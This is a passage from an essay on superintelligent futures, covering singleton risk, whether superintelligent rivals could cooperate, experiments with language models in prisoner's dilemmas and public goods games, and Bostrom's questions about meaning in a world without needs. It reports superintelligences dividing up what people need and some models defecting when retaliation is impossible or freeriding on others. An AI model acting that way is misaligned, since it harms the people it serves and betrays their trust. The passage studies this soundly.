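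Whether trying to create a singleton is worth the risk depends heavily on how bad a bad one would be. Suppose a good singleton would bring the best possible future, worth 1, while a future with nothing good or bad in it is worth 0 and unrestrained competition is worth 0.1. If a bad singleton would be worth 0, trying to create one makes sense as long as the chance of getting a good one is above 10 per cent. If a bad singleton would be a cruel tyranny worth −1, that chance has to be above 55 per cent. If competition would also turn out fairly well, at 0.5, the chance has to be above 75 per cent. Nobody knows these values, and people who are sure a singleton is the answer have usually imagined a good one.

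Partial restraint may be safer. Governments let companies compete on price but forbid them to poison each other's staff, and a questioner at Carlsmith's talk said his conclusion sounded much like how liberal democracies handle capitalism. Carlsmith accepted the comparison. The details are harder to work out for advanced minds, because rules that stop only the worst lineages must keep working for as long as anyone can build new ones. He also notes that some of this control may be needed anyway, to keep people from creating minds that want to cause suffering or weapons that could destroy everything.

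Another questioner asked what would happen if a civilisation that had restrained itself met aliens that had not. Carlsmith replied that the restrained one would lose or be drawn into an arms race, but he guessed that life is so rare that no aliens are within reach.

Distance is a more certain difficulty. In a civilisation 10,000 light years in radius, a colony at the edge that asked the capital for permission would wait 20,000 years for the answer. A singleton that large could not govern by sending orders. Every colony would have to keep the same laws, and the same determination to enforce them, for thousands of years without correction. Patient minds also need this stability if they are to compete without changing what they want. Both ways of escaping evolution are therefore more plausible if software can keep its aims unchanged for that long. Otherwise, a colony founded to prevent runaway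 copying may eventually begin copying itself.

Hanson expects our distant descendants to find it far harder to coordinate across the whole of civilisation than we do today. So if there are to be rules about which minds may multiply, people would do best to agree on them before the first ships leave, while everyone affected still lives close enough together to discuss them.

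## Can very capable rivals settle disputes without a fight?

An agreement about who may multiply helps only if the parties keep it. In August 2023, Yudkowsky held a YouTube debate on the dangers of AI with George Hotz, a programmer who became famous as a teenager for unlocking the iPhone. Near the end, they flatly disagreed about whether superintelligences could trust each other enough to cooperate.

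Hotz thought very capable rivals could not settle their disputes peacefully and would go on fighting indefinitely. Yudkowsky thought such clever minds would badly want to avoid wasteful fights and would find a way to do so. Hotz was still the more optimistic about what would happen to people, because he hoped that machines busy with each other would leave people alone for a long time. Yudkowsky expected the machines to make peace and then divide up everything, including what people need to live.

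### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and neither can make a binding promise.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3 each | 0 for the first, 5 for the second |
| First player defects | 5 for the first, 0 for the second | 1 each |

If the second player cooperates, the first earns 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the second player defects, the first earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had cooperated. Greater intelligence doesn't change these numbers, so a superintelligence might reach the same bad result sooner. The day after the debate, Hotz wrote on his blog, geohot, that he was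 "99% sure" two complex systems with limited time could not escape this result.

### Programs that read each other

Computer programs playing the prisoner's dilemma can cooperate without being exploited if each can read the other's code before it moves. The simplest program that does this cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two copies earn 3 each, but one extra space in either program's code would make both defect. A program could instead run the other to see what it does, but if both do this, neither ever finishes.

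*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihaly Barasz and five co-authors, including Yudkowsky, describes a better program called FairBot. FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on what the other will do.

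1. Consider the claim "both programs cooperate".
2. If a proof of this claim existed, each program would find it, learn that the other was going to cooperate, and cooperate too. The claim would then be true.
3. Anyone can work out step 2 by reading the two programs, so step 2 itself has a proof.
4. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if one can prove "if this claim has a proof, then it is true", one can also prove the claim.
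5. So a proof that both programs cooperate does exist. Both find it, and both cooperate.

The fourth step is the surprising one because it seems to let the programs assume what they are supposed to prove. Löb's theorem shows that this reasoning is sound for mathematical proof, though it would be a poor way to reason about most things.

If FairBot's logic is sound, no program can cheat it, because it cooperates only when it can prove that the other program will too. But it also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, and so earns 3 when it could have earned 5. The same paper describes PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but takes advantage of programs that cooperate with everybody.

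These results assume unlimited time to search for proofs. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, later showed that the programs still cooperate if they consider only proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough. With two co-authors, he also found that a seemingly friendlier design can fail. If two programs each cooperate unless they find a proof that the other will defect, both defect. The reasoning is the same as in the five steps, with "cooperate" replaced by "defect" throughout.

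### Is that the code that runs?

Hotz knew about this research and did not think it would help. It concerns small programs that are easy to reason about, whereas he expects AI systems to remain huge tables of numbers that nobody can prove much about. He is right that no method can predict what every possible program will do. But rivals who want to cooperate only have to predict each other, and each has a reason to make itself easier to predict.

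It is harder to know whether a rival runs the code it shows. A rival could show a FairBot but run a program that always defects. Even the real source code may not show everything a program will do. In 1984 Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed that the software that translates source code into machine instructions can add an instruction that appears nowhere in the source.

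Showing the real code is also dangerous. In the same geohot post, Hotz says he would never give his source code to someone he was negotiating with. He made his name by finding flaws in other people's systems, so he has a good idea of what a rival might do with the code.

Rivals could avoid this danger by each writing a small program to negotiate for them. The two programs would read each other on a neutral machine that announced only the deal they reached, so the rivals' own workings would stay secret. The rivals would still have to obey the result. To ensure that they did, they might first put whatever they were disputing under the control of a machine they had built together, with each side inspecting every part. Many phones already contain a separate chip with a secret key that the rest of the phone cannot read, which the chip can use to certify that the phone is genuine. A rival that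 made its own chips could fake such a guarantee, so both sides would have to watch the chips being made.

Hotz is probably right about two strangers who meet once and cannot inspect anything. But his figure of 99 per cent seems much too high for rivals who have years to prepare, because they need only one arrangement that works. Yudkowsky argues that they would strongly want such an arrangement, but that does not mean one exists.

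### Why rational parties fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why two countries would fight a war, which destroys things they could have shared, instead of agreeing on the likely result beforehand.

Suppose North and South both want territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 in the fighting, win or lose. Each can therefore expect 50 − 20 = 30 from war. Any split that gives North between 30 and 70 leaves both better off than war would.

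That range is 40 wide, which is the total cost of the war. Such a range exists whenever war is costly and both sides agree on the odds. More destructive weapons make it wider. If war cost each side 45, both would prefer any split between 5 and 95 to fighting.

Fearon concluded that rational parties fight only when something stops them from finding or keeping a deal that both would prefer to fighting. He considered three obstacles: private information, the inability to make binding promises, and prizes that nobody can divide.

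### Which obstacles would intelligence remove?

Private information matters because each side has a reason to lie about it. Suppose North makes a single offer without knowing whether war would cost South 20 or only 5. If the cost is 20, South will accept 30. If it is 5, South expects 45 from fighting and will accept nothing less. North can offer 45, which South will accept either way, and keep 55. Or it can offer 30, keeping 70 if South accepts and expecting 30 from war if South refuses.

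If North thinks there is a two-thirds chance that South would lose 20 by fighting, the lower offer is worth about 57 to North on average. North therefore makes the lower offer, and war follows one time in three. South can't prevent this by announcing that it would lose only 5, because it would say the same if it would lose 20.

Neither side makes a mistake in this example, so better reasoning alone would not prevent the war. North would do better if it could discover South's true costs, but if both become cleverer, South also gets better at hiding them. Sometimes a side cannot prove its strength without losing it. If South has a secret way into North's computers, it could prove this only by revealing the flaw, which North would then repair.

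Intelligence should help more when the two sides disagree because one of them has reasoned badly. If both are 80 per cent sure of winning, each expects 60 from war, and no division of 100 gives both 60. Better forecasters with the same evidence would not both be so confident.

The inability to make binding promises matters most when power is shifting. Suppose the odds are even today, but by next year South would win 95 per cent of the time. South would then expect 75 from a war, so North could hope to keep at most 25. North expects 30 from fighting today. South would gladly promise to let North keep 40, but nothing would stop South from demanding more next year, so North may attack now. A large advantage for whoever strikes first also makes it hard to settle. If the attacker wins 80 per cent of the time, each side expects 60 from attacking first, and no division gives both that much.

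Greater intelligence could make these problems worse, because a mind that copies or improves itself quickly might overtake its rivals within weeks. But readable code would also help most in such cases. If South could prove today that it would keep its promise next year, North would have no reason to attack.

Some prizes are hard to divide, including many positional goods. Fearon thought this seldom explains wars, since people can pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Tossing a coin for a prize of 100 gives each side 50 on average, compared with 30 from war. But once the coin has landed, the loser has nothing and could still expect 30 from fighting. The political scientist Robert Powell argued in 2006 that indivisible prizes therefore cause war only if the rivals cannot commit to accepting the result of the toss.

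Intelligence by itself would mainly prevent wars caused by bad forecasts. Binding promises would prevent many of the others, but they require trustworthy machines or institutions as well as clever negotiators.

Even a lasting peace might be wasteful or cruel. The terms of a deal depend on who would win a war, so both sides have a reason to keep arming, and they could waste as much on this as equal rivals do in the contest model. A party that would certainly lose has no bargaining power, because if it expects −20 from fighting, it does better to accept a deal that gives it nothing. Yudkowsky fears people would be in roughly this position among superintelligences.

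### Cleverer people who meet again

Most rivals deal with each other more than once, which gives them a reason to cooperate even if they cannot read each other's minds. Suppose two people play the prisoner's dilemma, with a three-in-four chance of another round after each one. They can expect to play four rounds. If both always cooperate, each can expect 12 points. If one defects at once and the other never cooperates again, the defector gets 5 points in the first round and can expect about 3 more over the remaining rounds, for a total of 8.

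The economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos tested whether more intelligent people are better at exploiting this. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), they gave participants a test of abstract reasoning, then grouped the higher scorers separately from the lower scorers. People in each group played a series of repeated games for money with changing partners. Both sets of groups cooperated at similar rates at first, but with practice cooperation rose towards 100 per cent among the higher scorers and fell among the lower scorers.

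The gap disappeared when another round was less likely, so the higher scorers seem to have been better at cooperating when it benefited them in the long run, rather than simply kinder. The economist Garett Jones had earlier compared experiments at different American universities and found that students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every extra 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, a standard admissions test. Universities differ in many other ways, though, so the experiment by Proto and his colleagues is better evidence.

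It is also some of the best evidence against the idea that more intelligent equals must make each other's lives worse. But the participants risked only small sums and could not eliminate each other. A rival that could destroy its opponent in the first round would not have to consider how that opponent would respond in later rounds.

### What language models do

Researchers can have language models play such games thousands of times, and some early results seemed to weaken the view that intelligence encourages cooperation. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. This table shows how often each cooperated in 100 trials of a single-round prisoner's dilemma.

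| Company and models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o and o1 | 95 | 16 |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek: V3 and R1 | 3 | 0 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking | 100 | 96 |

They also had groups of four models play ten rounds of a *public goods game*, in which players can contribute to a pot that benefits everyone. All-GPT-4o groups earned over five times as much as all-o1 groups. But in mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by sharing the pot while contributing less.

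OpenAI's two models differ in more than reasoning. The Claude comparison isolates reasoning better because it uses the same model with extended thinking on or off, and cooperation hardly changed. Li and Shirado did find that GPT-4o contributed in 33 per cent of trials, instead of 96, when they made it reason in fifteen steps. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial they included ensuring its self-interest. Reasoning may therefore have changed its goal as well as how carefully it thought.

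In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for fifteen rounds. Each player received 20 tokens a round. Each token given to a shared pot became 1.6 tokens, split equally among the players sharing that pot, so a player who gave a token got back only about 0.23 when all seven shared one pot. Players could also join a group in which members paid to reward or punish each other.

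Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary model, gave an average of 18.7 tokens, close to the 18.3 that people gave in an earlier experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini gave only 5.4. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, gave 9.3 tokens at its lowest reasoning setting, 11.1 at the middle one and 12.6 at the highest. The 12.6 figure comes from a single run, but it gives little support to the idea that more reasoning always means less giving.

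Some models withhold help even when they would lose nothing by giving it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), OpenAI's o3 used words such as "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times in its private reasoning, although the task involved no market or money.

Newer models do not simply continue this trend. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), de Melo, Feng and colleagues had models play twenty rounds against scripted opponents. The reasoning models Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated between 52 and 57 per cent of the time, which was about as often as older models without reasoning, or more often. They cooperated 91 per cent of the time with generous opponents but only 18 per cent with exploitative ones.

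The same researchers tried a game in which cooperating is always best for the player who does it. The older models cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, while the newer ones always did. An older model's seemingly kind or selfish choices may therefore partly reflect a poor understanding of the game. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to reasoning, because the newer models were also trained differently and had to explain every move.

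Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, while people average about 37 per cent when they play a prisoner's dilemma once. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its reasoning ability was. Over successive generations, OpenAI's small models became less cooperative and Google's models became more cooperative. But many smaller models played against each other as well as against fixed strategies, while the leading ones faced only fixed strategies, usually once for each game and opponent, so the rates for GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6 are not directly comparable. The trial counts in the paper also do not add up.

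Small changes in a game can also greatly affect how often a model cooperates. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 4 Scout cooperated between 7 and 54 per cent of the time in a trust game, depending on how much of the past it could see. Llama 3.3 70B almost always cooperated in both a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Yet in a separate study, Affonso found that the same model cooperated only 14 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated, and 22 per cent after its opponent had defected.

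These experiments therefore give little support to any general rule that greater intelligence makes machines either more or less cooperative. The models play for points that have no use outside the game, were probably trained on many explanations of the prisoner's dilemma, and are far from able to inspect each other as FairBot does. The results suggest that developers can influence how their systems treat rivals, which makes it harder to predict conflict or peace from intelligence alone.

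A good record of cooperation may not be enough to show that a rival will keep cooperating. In the experiment by de Melo and colleagues, Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.2 cooperated about equally often overall. But in the last round against a generous opponent, when nobody could retaliate, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. A superintelligence choosing an ally would want to know in advance whether the ally would still cooperate once it no longer needed the alliance.

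## Would life be pointless if nothing needed doing?

Suppose the rivals keep the peace, machines supply whatever people need, and nobody is ill or poor. Bostrom starts *Deep Utopia* from roughly this point and asks what people would do all day. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), a podcast interview, he compares practical needs to an insect's outer skeleton, which gives the soft parts their shape. Needs such as earning the rent and brushing their teeth give people's lives structure, and without them people might become what he calls "contented pleasure blobs". He is ultimately optimistic, but he thinks people might have to give up some of their current values.

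### Shallow and deep redundancy

Bostrom distinguishes two ways in which people might stop being useful. In *shallow redundancy*, machines do all the paid work, but people still have practical reasons to do things. They have to exercise to stay fit, study to learn Italian, and look after their children because the children need them. In *deep redundancy*, even these reasons disappear. In his review of the book, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) mentions two of Bostrom's examples. Tiny robots could condition people's bodies while they slept, so nobody would need to go running. An AI could edit people's brains to add knowledge and skills, so nobody would need to study.

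Bostrom thinks shallow redundancy is the much easier problem. His solution is a culture of leisure, in which people learn to enjoy conversation, nature, sport and the arts. According to a *Book review* of *Deep Utopia* on the GreaterWrong site, some of his more persuasive evidence is that people don't always see life without a job as a failure. Nobody pities children for not working in a mine, and many workers look forward to retirement. Agatonović (2025) points out that work has traditionally been a way for people to fulfil their potential. But under shallow redundancy, an unemployed carpenter can still improve by practising, and nobody can do that for him.

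Deep redundancy would take away even that, though brain editing would be extremely difficult. Bostrom explains in Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025) that a machine would have to read the state of millions to trillions of connections between brain cells, work out what they encode, and change them without damaging what the person already knows or altering their personality too much. He thinks only a mature superintelligence could do this. Until then, anyone who wants to understand Kant will have to read him, so deep redundancy might come long after the last paid job has gone.

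Bringing up a child is the most troubling example. Arena Magazine's *a solved world* describes an AI nanny that is responsive, stimulating and "flawed in all the right ways". If a child would be better off with the nanny, parents who insist on doing bedtime themselves are putting their own wishes before the child's interests. Bostrom answers, in the interview with Bi, that a parent and child already have a relationship, and that continuing it has a value of its own. Something would be lost if a robot took the parent's place, even if nobody noticed. That seems right for a ten-year-old but is less convincing for a newborn, who has hardly any relationship to continue.

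### Bored, uninterested or useless

People who call such a life pointless may be making any of three complaints: that they would be bored, that they would have nothing interesting to attend to, or that they would make no difference. These don't always go together. A night watchman at a dam is bored and has only a concrete wall to look at, but he may save a town by noticing a crack. A teenager whose parents drag him round the Louvre is bored even though the rooms are full of interesting things. A widow who spends her evenings reading about Byzantium isn't bored and has plenty to interest her, but her reading makes no difference to anyone.

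Suppose the watchman takes a harmless pill that makes him gaze at the wall with delight. He is no longer bored, but the wall is as dull as before and the town is no safer. It may even be less safe, because a bored watchman gets up and walks around. Boredom, like pain, is useful because it prompts people to do something else. According to the GreaterWrong review, Bostrom imagines an "exoskin", a layer of invisible sensors that would pull a hand off a hot plate without causing pain. Engineers might similarly replace boredom with a painless nudge to look for something better.

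Technology could supply a sense of meaning too. The writer Scott Alexander notes in *Book Review: Deep Utopia* that people often call taking the drug MDMA the most meaningful experience of their lives, and a superintelligence could presumably produce such feelings at will. So he thinks people in Bostrom's world need never feel empty, but he worries that they might feel happy and fulfilled without good reason.

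Some philosophers would say that things are interesting only to someone who takes an interest in them. If they are right, the pill that cures the watchman's boredom also gives him something interesting to look at. But the pill cannot make his watching make a difference, because whether the dam holds does not depend on how he feels.

### Five answers

Bostrom offers five answers to the problem of purpose, each for people the previous one doesn't satisfy. The Independent reports that he calls them "five rings of defence".

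He begins with pleasure. In the Clearer Thinking interview, he says people dismiss it too quickly because they picture an addict on a flea-infested mattress. He finds raw pleasure intellectually uninteresting, but thinks it might turn out to be the most important thing in a good future. It would certainly relieve boredom, but someone in permanent bliss might have nothing worth attending to and might do nothing for anybody.

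The second answer is to attach the pleasure to something that deserves it, such as a beautiful landscape, a deep truth or a good person. Bostrom compares this to traditional ideas of heaven, in which the blessed contemplate God. Alexander suggests that people could gain a great critic's judgement, or minds able to appreciate art as far beyond Shakespeare as Shakespeare is beyond a tree frog. This answers the complaint that people would have nothing interesting to attend to, at least while there are still interesting things left. But people would still only be an audience, and the art would be just as good without them.

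Bostrom's third answer is activity that people enjoy for its own sake. Daniel Smith, in a Times of Israel blog, lists some of Bostrom's suggestions, including building sandcastles, watching birds and witty banter. Alexander imagines a British aristocrat who reads the paper, walks the dog, plays snooker and finishes the day with a Jane Austen novel. He is probably happy, and few people would accuse him of cheating. But little in his day can go wrong, and activities like birdwatching don't need doing.

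For people who want effort and the risk of failure, Bostrom proposes artificial purpose. A golfer's goal is to get a ball into eighteen holes using only a club, so carrying the ball to each hole doesn't count. Because the goal includes this rule, a machine that can put the ball in the hole instantly doesn't make golf redundant, just as helicopters haven't stopped people climbing mountains. The golfer still has something difficult to do that only the golfer can do. But artificial purpose doesn't answer the complaint about making no difference, because no one is worse off if the ball stays in the long grass.

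The last answer is the only one that addresses this complaint. Suppose Anna wants Ben to be happy, and Ben wants Anna herself to do something for him. Anna has a real purpose that she cannot hand over to a machine. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts Clearer Thinking, gives the example of a wedding speech. An AI might write a better one, but the couple might be disappointed if their friend put no thought into it. Traditions can work the same way. Alexander points out that no robot can fast for someone on Yom Kippur, and that if a grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, only they can do it.

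Alexander finds some versions of this answer a little gimmicky. For example, one person might pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, just to give the climber a purpose. The couple, by contrast, want the wedding speech whether or not their friend needs something to do. Purposes like giving that speech seem as real as many that people have now.

They would be less secure, though, if people could redesign themselves. Bostrom expects human nature to become "entirely malleable" once technology is mature, so a couple disappointed with the speech could remove their disappointment. Their friend's effort would matter only as long as they chose to keep caring about it. That may not be a serious objection, because people can already talk themselves out of minding when a friend misses their birthday, and most still think the friend should have come.

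The more serious problem is how little there would be to do. Alexander doubts that anyone in deep utopia could directly affect large numbers of living people without resorting to a gimmick, but he adds that most people don't do so today. This is true if it means starting a revolution or curing a disease, but a bus driver gets hundreds of people to work every day, and a father of young children is useful from six in the morning. A person whom others needed only for weddings and religious festivals would have little to do the rest of the time.

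Bostrom hopes that what he calls quiet values, such as honouring one's ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape, would give people some reasons to act. He compares these values to stars, which are hidden by sunlight during the day. He thinks that once the urgent problems were gone, people would notice these subtler reasons and be right to give them more weight. The idea is attractive, but it assumes that such reasons exist. Retirement offers mixed evidence, since many retired people take up family history but many also watch a lot of television.

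### How much pleasure makes up for lost meaning?

Bostrom suggests that even if life in deep utopia had less meaning, its pleasures might make up for the loss. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never defends a way of weighing pleasure against meaning, and without one nobody can tell whether the pleasures would make up for the loss.

Suppose a good life today contains 5 units of pleasure and 5 of meaning, while a life in deep utopia contains 50 units of pleasure and either no meaning or 1 unit of it, from things like wedding speeches.

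| How to judge a life | Today | Utopia, no meaning | Utopia, a little meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add pleasure and meaning | 10 | 50 | 51 |
| Multiply them | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| Count only the smaller | 5 | 0 | 1 |

If pleasure and meaning simply add up, utopia is far better than life today and the wedding speeches hardly matter. If they multiply, utopia without meaning is worthless, but a single unit of meaning makes it twice as good as life today. Bostrom's last and most demanding answer would then matter more than the other four. If only the smaller quantity counts, no amount of pleasure can make up for the loss of meaning. This third rule seems too strict, because people with more pleasure than meaning in their lives sometimes skip a worthwhile committee meeting to go to the beach, and this doesn't always seem to be a mistake. Choosing between the other two rules is much harder.

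Philosophers also disagree about how much meaning would be lost. According to Hammerton, Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value. If machines do everything better, people can't meet this condition. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to be a virtuous person who loves and appreciates what is good, since people in utopia would have better opportunities to do this. He also develops his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", in which a meaningful life need not produce anything good. Hammerton finds the theory plausible but complains that Bostrom does not systematically defend it against its rivals.

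The life of a hermit who admires every kind act he hears about but never does one himself seems to lack something, which supports Metz. But part of what seems wrong is that he ignores people who need his help. In deep utopia nobody would need it, so our low opinion of hermits today is a poor guide to how we should judge one there.

Metz's condition may also be easier to meet than it looks, because a person can produce something good without being indispensable. If two lifeguards see a child drowning and one rescues the child, that lifeguard has saved a life, even though the other would have done it. Likewise, someone who bakes bread for a neighbour has produced something good, even if a machine would otherwise have baked it. But if the second lifeguard is much faster, the first should stay out of the water. In deep utopia the machine is nearly always faster, so people can produce value without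 harming anyone only when the recipient loses nothing by having a human do the job.

The GreaterWrong reviewer prefers another reply, which Bostrom mentions only briefly: some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose altogether. On this view, people who complain about making no difference have the wrong desire and would be better off without it. The reviewer also expects that anyone who lived for millions of years would come to feel very differently about purpose. Even if that's true, the change might not be an improvement. People lose nothing by giving up the desire to matter if it is a mistake, but if it isn't, those who edited it out of their minds would be like the watchman admiring his wall.

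### Must an endless life become tedious?

Schopenhauer thought people would be bored as soon as they had everything they wanted. The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued instead that they would be bored eventually. His essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973) takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, whose father gave her an elixir of life. In Williams's telling, she has been 42 for three hundred years. Everything has become joyless to her, so she refuses another dose and dies.

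Williams's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People have a reason to go on living only if they want something that makes it worth staying alive, such as to finish a novel. Williams called this a *categorical desire*. Wanting a painkiller is only a *conditional desire*, because even someone who would rather be dead may want one while still alive.
2. A person's character limits what they can want in this way.
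3. In an endless life, everything that could matter to someone with that character eventually happens.
4. If the person's character stays the same, they run out of reasons to live.
5. If it changes enough to give them new reasons, it is doubtful that the same person is still there.

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, reply that people need not run out of pleasures. They rely partly on a distinction Fischer drew twenty years earlier. Some pleasures are *self-exhausting*. Someone who climbs a mountain only to prove that they can has no reason to climb it again. Others, such as good food, music, sex and prayer, are *repeatable*, and people can enjoy them indefinitely if they leave enough time in between. Bostrom makes the same point in a passage that Alexander quotes, where he says the 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on one's 200th birthday, may be as good as one drunk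 a century earlier.

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin also quote the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who still loved water after drinking it for sixty-two years. Thirst keeps returning, so water keeps its appeal, but the example is weaker than it looks because few people stay alive to drink water. In Williams's terms, the desire is conditional. Music and friendship are better examples. An old man may well want another year because of his garden and his friends, even if he expects it to be much like the last one.

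Their other reply is that people can have projects directed at something beyond themselves. They suggest that there will always be cures to look for, because new diseases will keep appearing. This cannot help anyone in deep utopia, where machines would find the cures first. Their example of novels is more convincing. They think Williams and his allies imagine life as a library with a fixed number of books, which an immortal would eventually finish. But people keep writing, so a reader who finished them all would have new ones to read.

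The philosopher Shelly Kagan doubts that this is enough. He thinks people who had seen billions of great paintings could still find ones they hadn't seen, but these would no longer be new in a way that engaged them. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin answer that looking at a painting is more than a way of collecting information, and that people often see more in a work when they return to it after living a little longer.

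Both sides are probably describing real people. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin quote the philosopher Connie Rosati, who observes that some people find nearly everything interesting while others tire of things easily, so how an endless life turns out depends on who is living it. This refutes Williams's claim that such a life must become tedious, but it doesn't show that most people would enjoy it.

Immortals could also ration what is new to them. Bostrom suggests to Bi that ignorance might become scarce, and that people might save some for a special occasion, like a bottle of champagne from a rare year. They might need some self-control to avoid asking the machines for the answers. An endless life is also much less risky for people who can leave it, as Elina Makropulos could by no longer taking the elixir.

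Technology could cure Elina's boredom without refuting Williams. A machine that changed her mood might keep her cheerful for another three hundred years while she still had nothing to live for. A machine that gave her new desires would raise the problem in the last step of Williams's argument, because after enough changes it would be unclear whether the person enjoying life was still Elina.

### Would very capable minds feel anything?

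Some minds might avoid boredom because they had no experiences. The philosopher Susan Schneider (2017) thinks a superintelligence might be one of them. In people, consciousness tends to accompany new tasks that require slow, careful thought. Learner drivers are aware of every gear change, but experienced drivers on a familiar road change gear without noticing. Orbiter's *Will Robots Wake Up?* applies this to a superintelligence that is already expert in everything. It might never meet anything new, so it could do all its work without noticing, like the experienced driver. A future full of such minds might be free of boredom, but it might also have nobody able to enjoy it.

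Schwitzgebel replies that a superintelligence could always find new challenges, perhaps by trying harder mathematical proofs or joining an intellectual arms race with other superintelligences. Schneider answers that it might meet new challenges without being conscious, because its mind might work very differently from ours. An octopus, for example, apparently has more neurons in its arms than in its brain, and the arms can act without the brain. She also thinks that engineers might never bother to make a machine conscious, even if they could. Likewise, an advanced civilisation might be able to build a gold sphere the size of Venus, but she bets that none ever will.

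She is right that intelligence doesn't guarantee consciousness. The argument that a mind might lose consciousness because everything is easy for it is less convincing. People feel a toothache acutely, though feeling it takes no skill and solves no puzzle. A commenter under Schneider's post, drawing on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, argues that the simplest consciousness is a feeling of what is happening here and now and has little to do with intelligence. So a superintelligence might do mathematics without experiencing thought and still enjoy, or suffer from, something else. In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), Schwitzgebel argues that people will have to decide whether to treat AI systems as conscious before they have adequate grounds for the decision.

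### Would rivals give life a purpose?

If Schwitzgebel is right that advanced minds will go on competing for resources, they will always have something that needs doing, such as defending their share of the galaxy. Bostrom's problem then seems to disappear, because they would not need games like golf to give them something to do.

But competition gives a purpose only to those whose own efforts affect the result. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom imagines two billionaires who keep lengthening their yachts because each wants the biggest in the world. Machines can design and build the yachts better than any person, so the rivalry gives the owners nothing they need to do.

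If more than yachts were at stake, people could be worse off than in Bostrom's utopia. If superintelligences fought over the land people lived on, people would have a great deal to lose and might be unable to do anything about it. They would be like civilians sheltering from a war, who seldom welcome any sense of purpose the danger gives them.

Politics might still need people. Bostrom barely discusses it, but Alexander suggests it as a source of meaning because people would still disagree about how to live after machines had met all their material needs. A machine could write a better speech about a new law, but it could not vote unless the rules allowed it.

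Competing minds would have something to do. In Tullock's contest between two equals, each one's effort matters, because whoever stopped alone would give up an even chance of the prize. But if both stopped and tossed a coin, each would have the same chance without any effort. So both have an excellent reason to work hard, even though their combined effort achieves nothing. That may satisfy someone who only wants to feel needed, but not someone who wants to have made the world better. A race to find a vaccine can satisfy both wishes, but nobody would need the vaccine in a world without disease.

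It would make no sense to welcome a struggle between superintelligences because it gave them something to do. Doctors who treat children with leukaemia have as clear a purpose as anyone, but nobody would bring the disease back to keep them in work. People who missed danger could have it without forcing it on everyone else. Bostrom briefly mentions zones where the machines would not rescue anyone, so a climber who fell on Everest might die. Alexander, who likes this idea more than anything else in the book, asks what should happen if a climber lying in a crevasse changes their mind. He suggests agreeing on a safe word beforehand, but a mind in an arms race might lose if it asked its rivals to stop.

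## Can contests between equals stay worth playing?

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that people in a perfect world would spend their lives playing games. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue whose hero is the idle insect from Aesop's fable, he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". By that definition, a climber who can stop by using a safe word is playing a kind of game, unlike a mind in an arms race. If Suits was right, and the players are about equally good, the value of their lives depends heavily on whether games between equals stay worth playing.

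### Suits's grasshopper

Suits's full definition has three parts. Players pursue a goal that someone could describe without mentioning the game, such as crossing a line on a track before anyone else. They follow rules that forbid the most efficient means, so a runner in the 200 metres may not cut across the infield. And they accept these rules because the rules make the game possible. The philosophers Hurka and Tasioulas, in *Games and the Good*, give the example of a farmer who harvests inefficiently by hand but isn't playing, since he does it only because he can't afford a machine.

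Willingness to accept rules also separates games from war. Suits tells a story about Ivan and Abdul, two retired generals who cheat at everything. One of their chess games turns into a contest with fast-drying glue and then an all-night brawl. Since neither will accept a rule, they decide that the only game left for them is a fight to the death. Then they notice that their agreement to start the next morning is a rule. In *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, Mitchell takes the story as a criticism of people who think only a final victory counts.

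The story also shows that the peaceful chess players of the far future can compete for ever without hurting each other only if both care more about having a good game than about winning by any means. Intelligence doesn't supply that preference, and Ivan and Abdul reach their conclusion by good logic.

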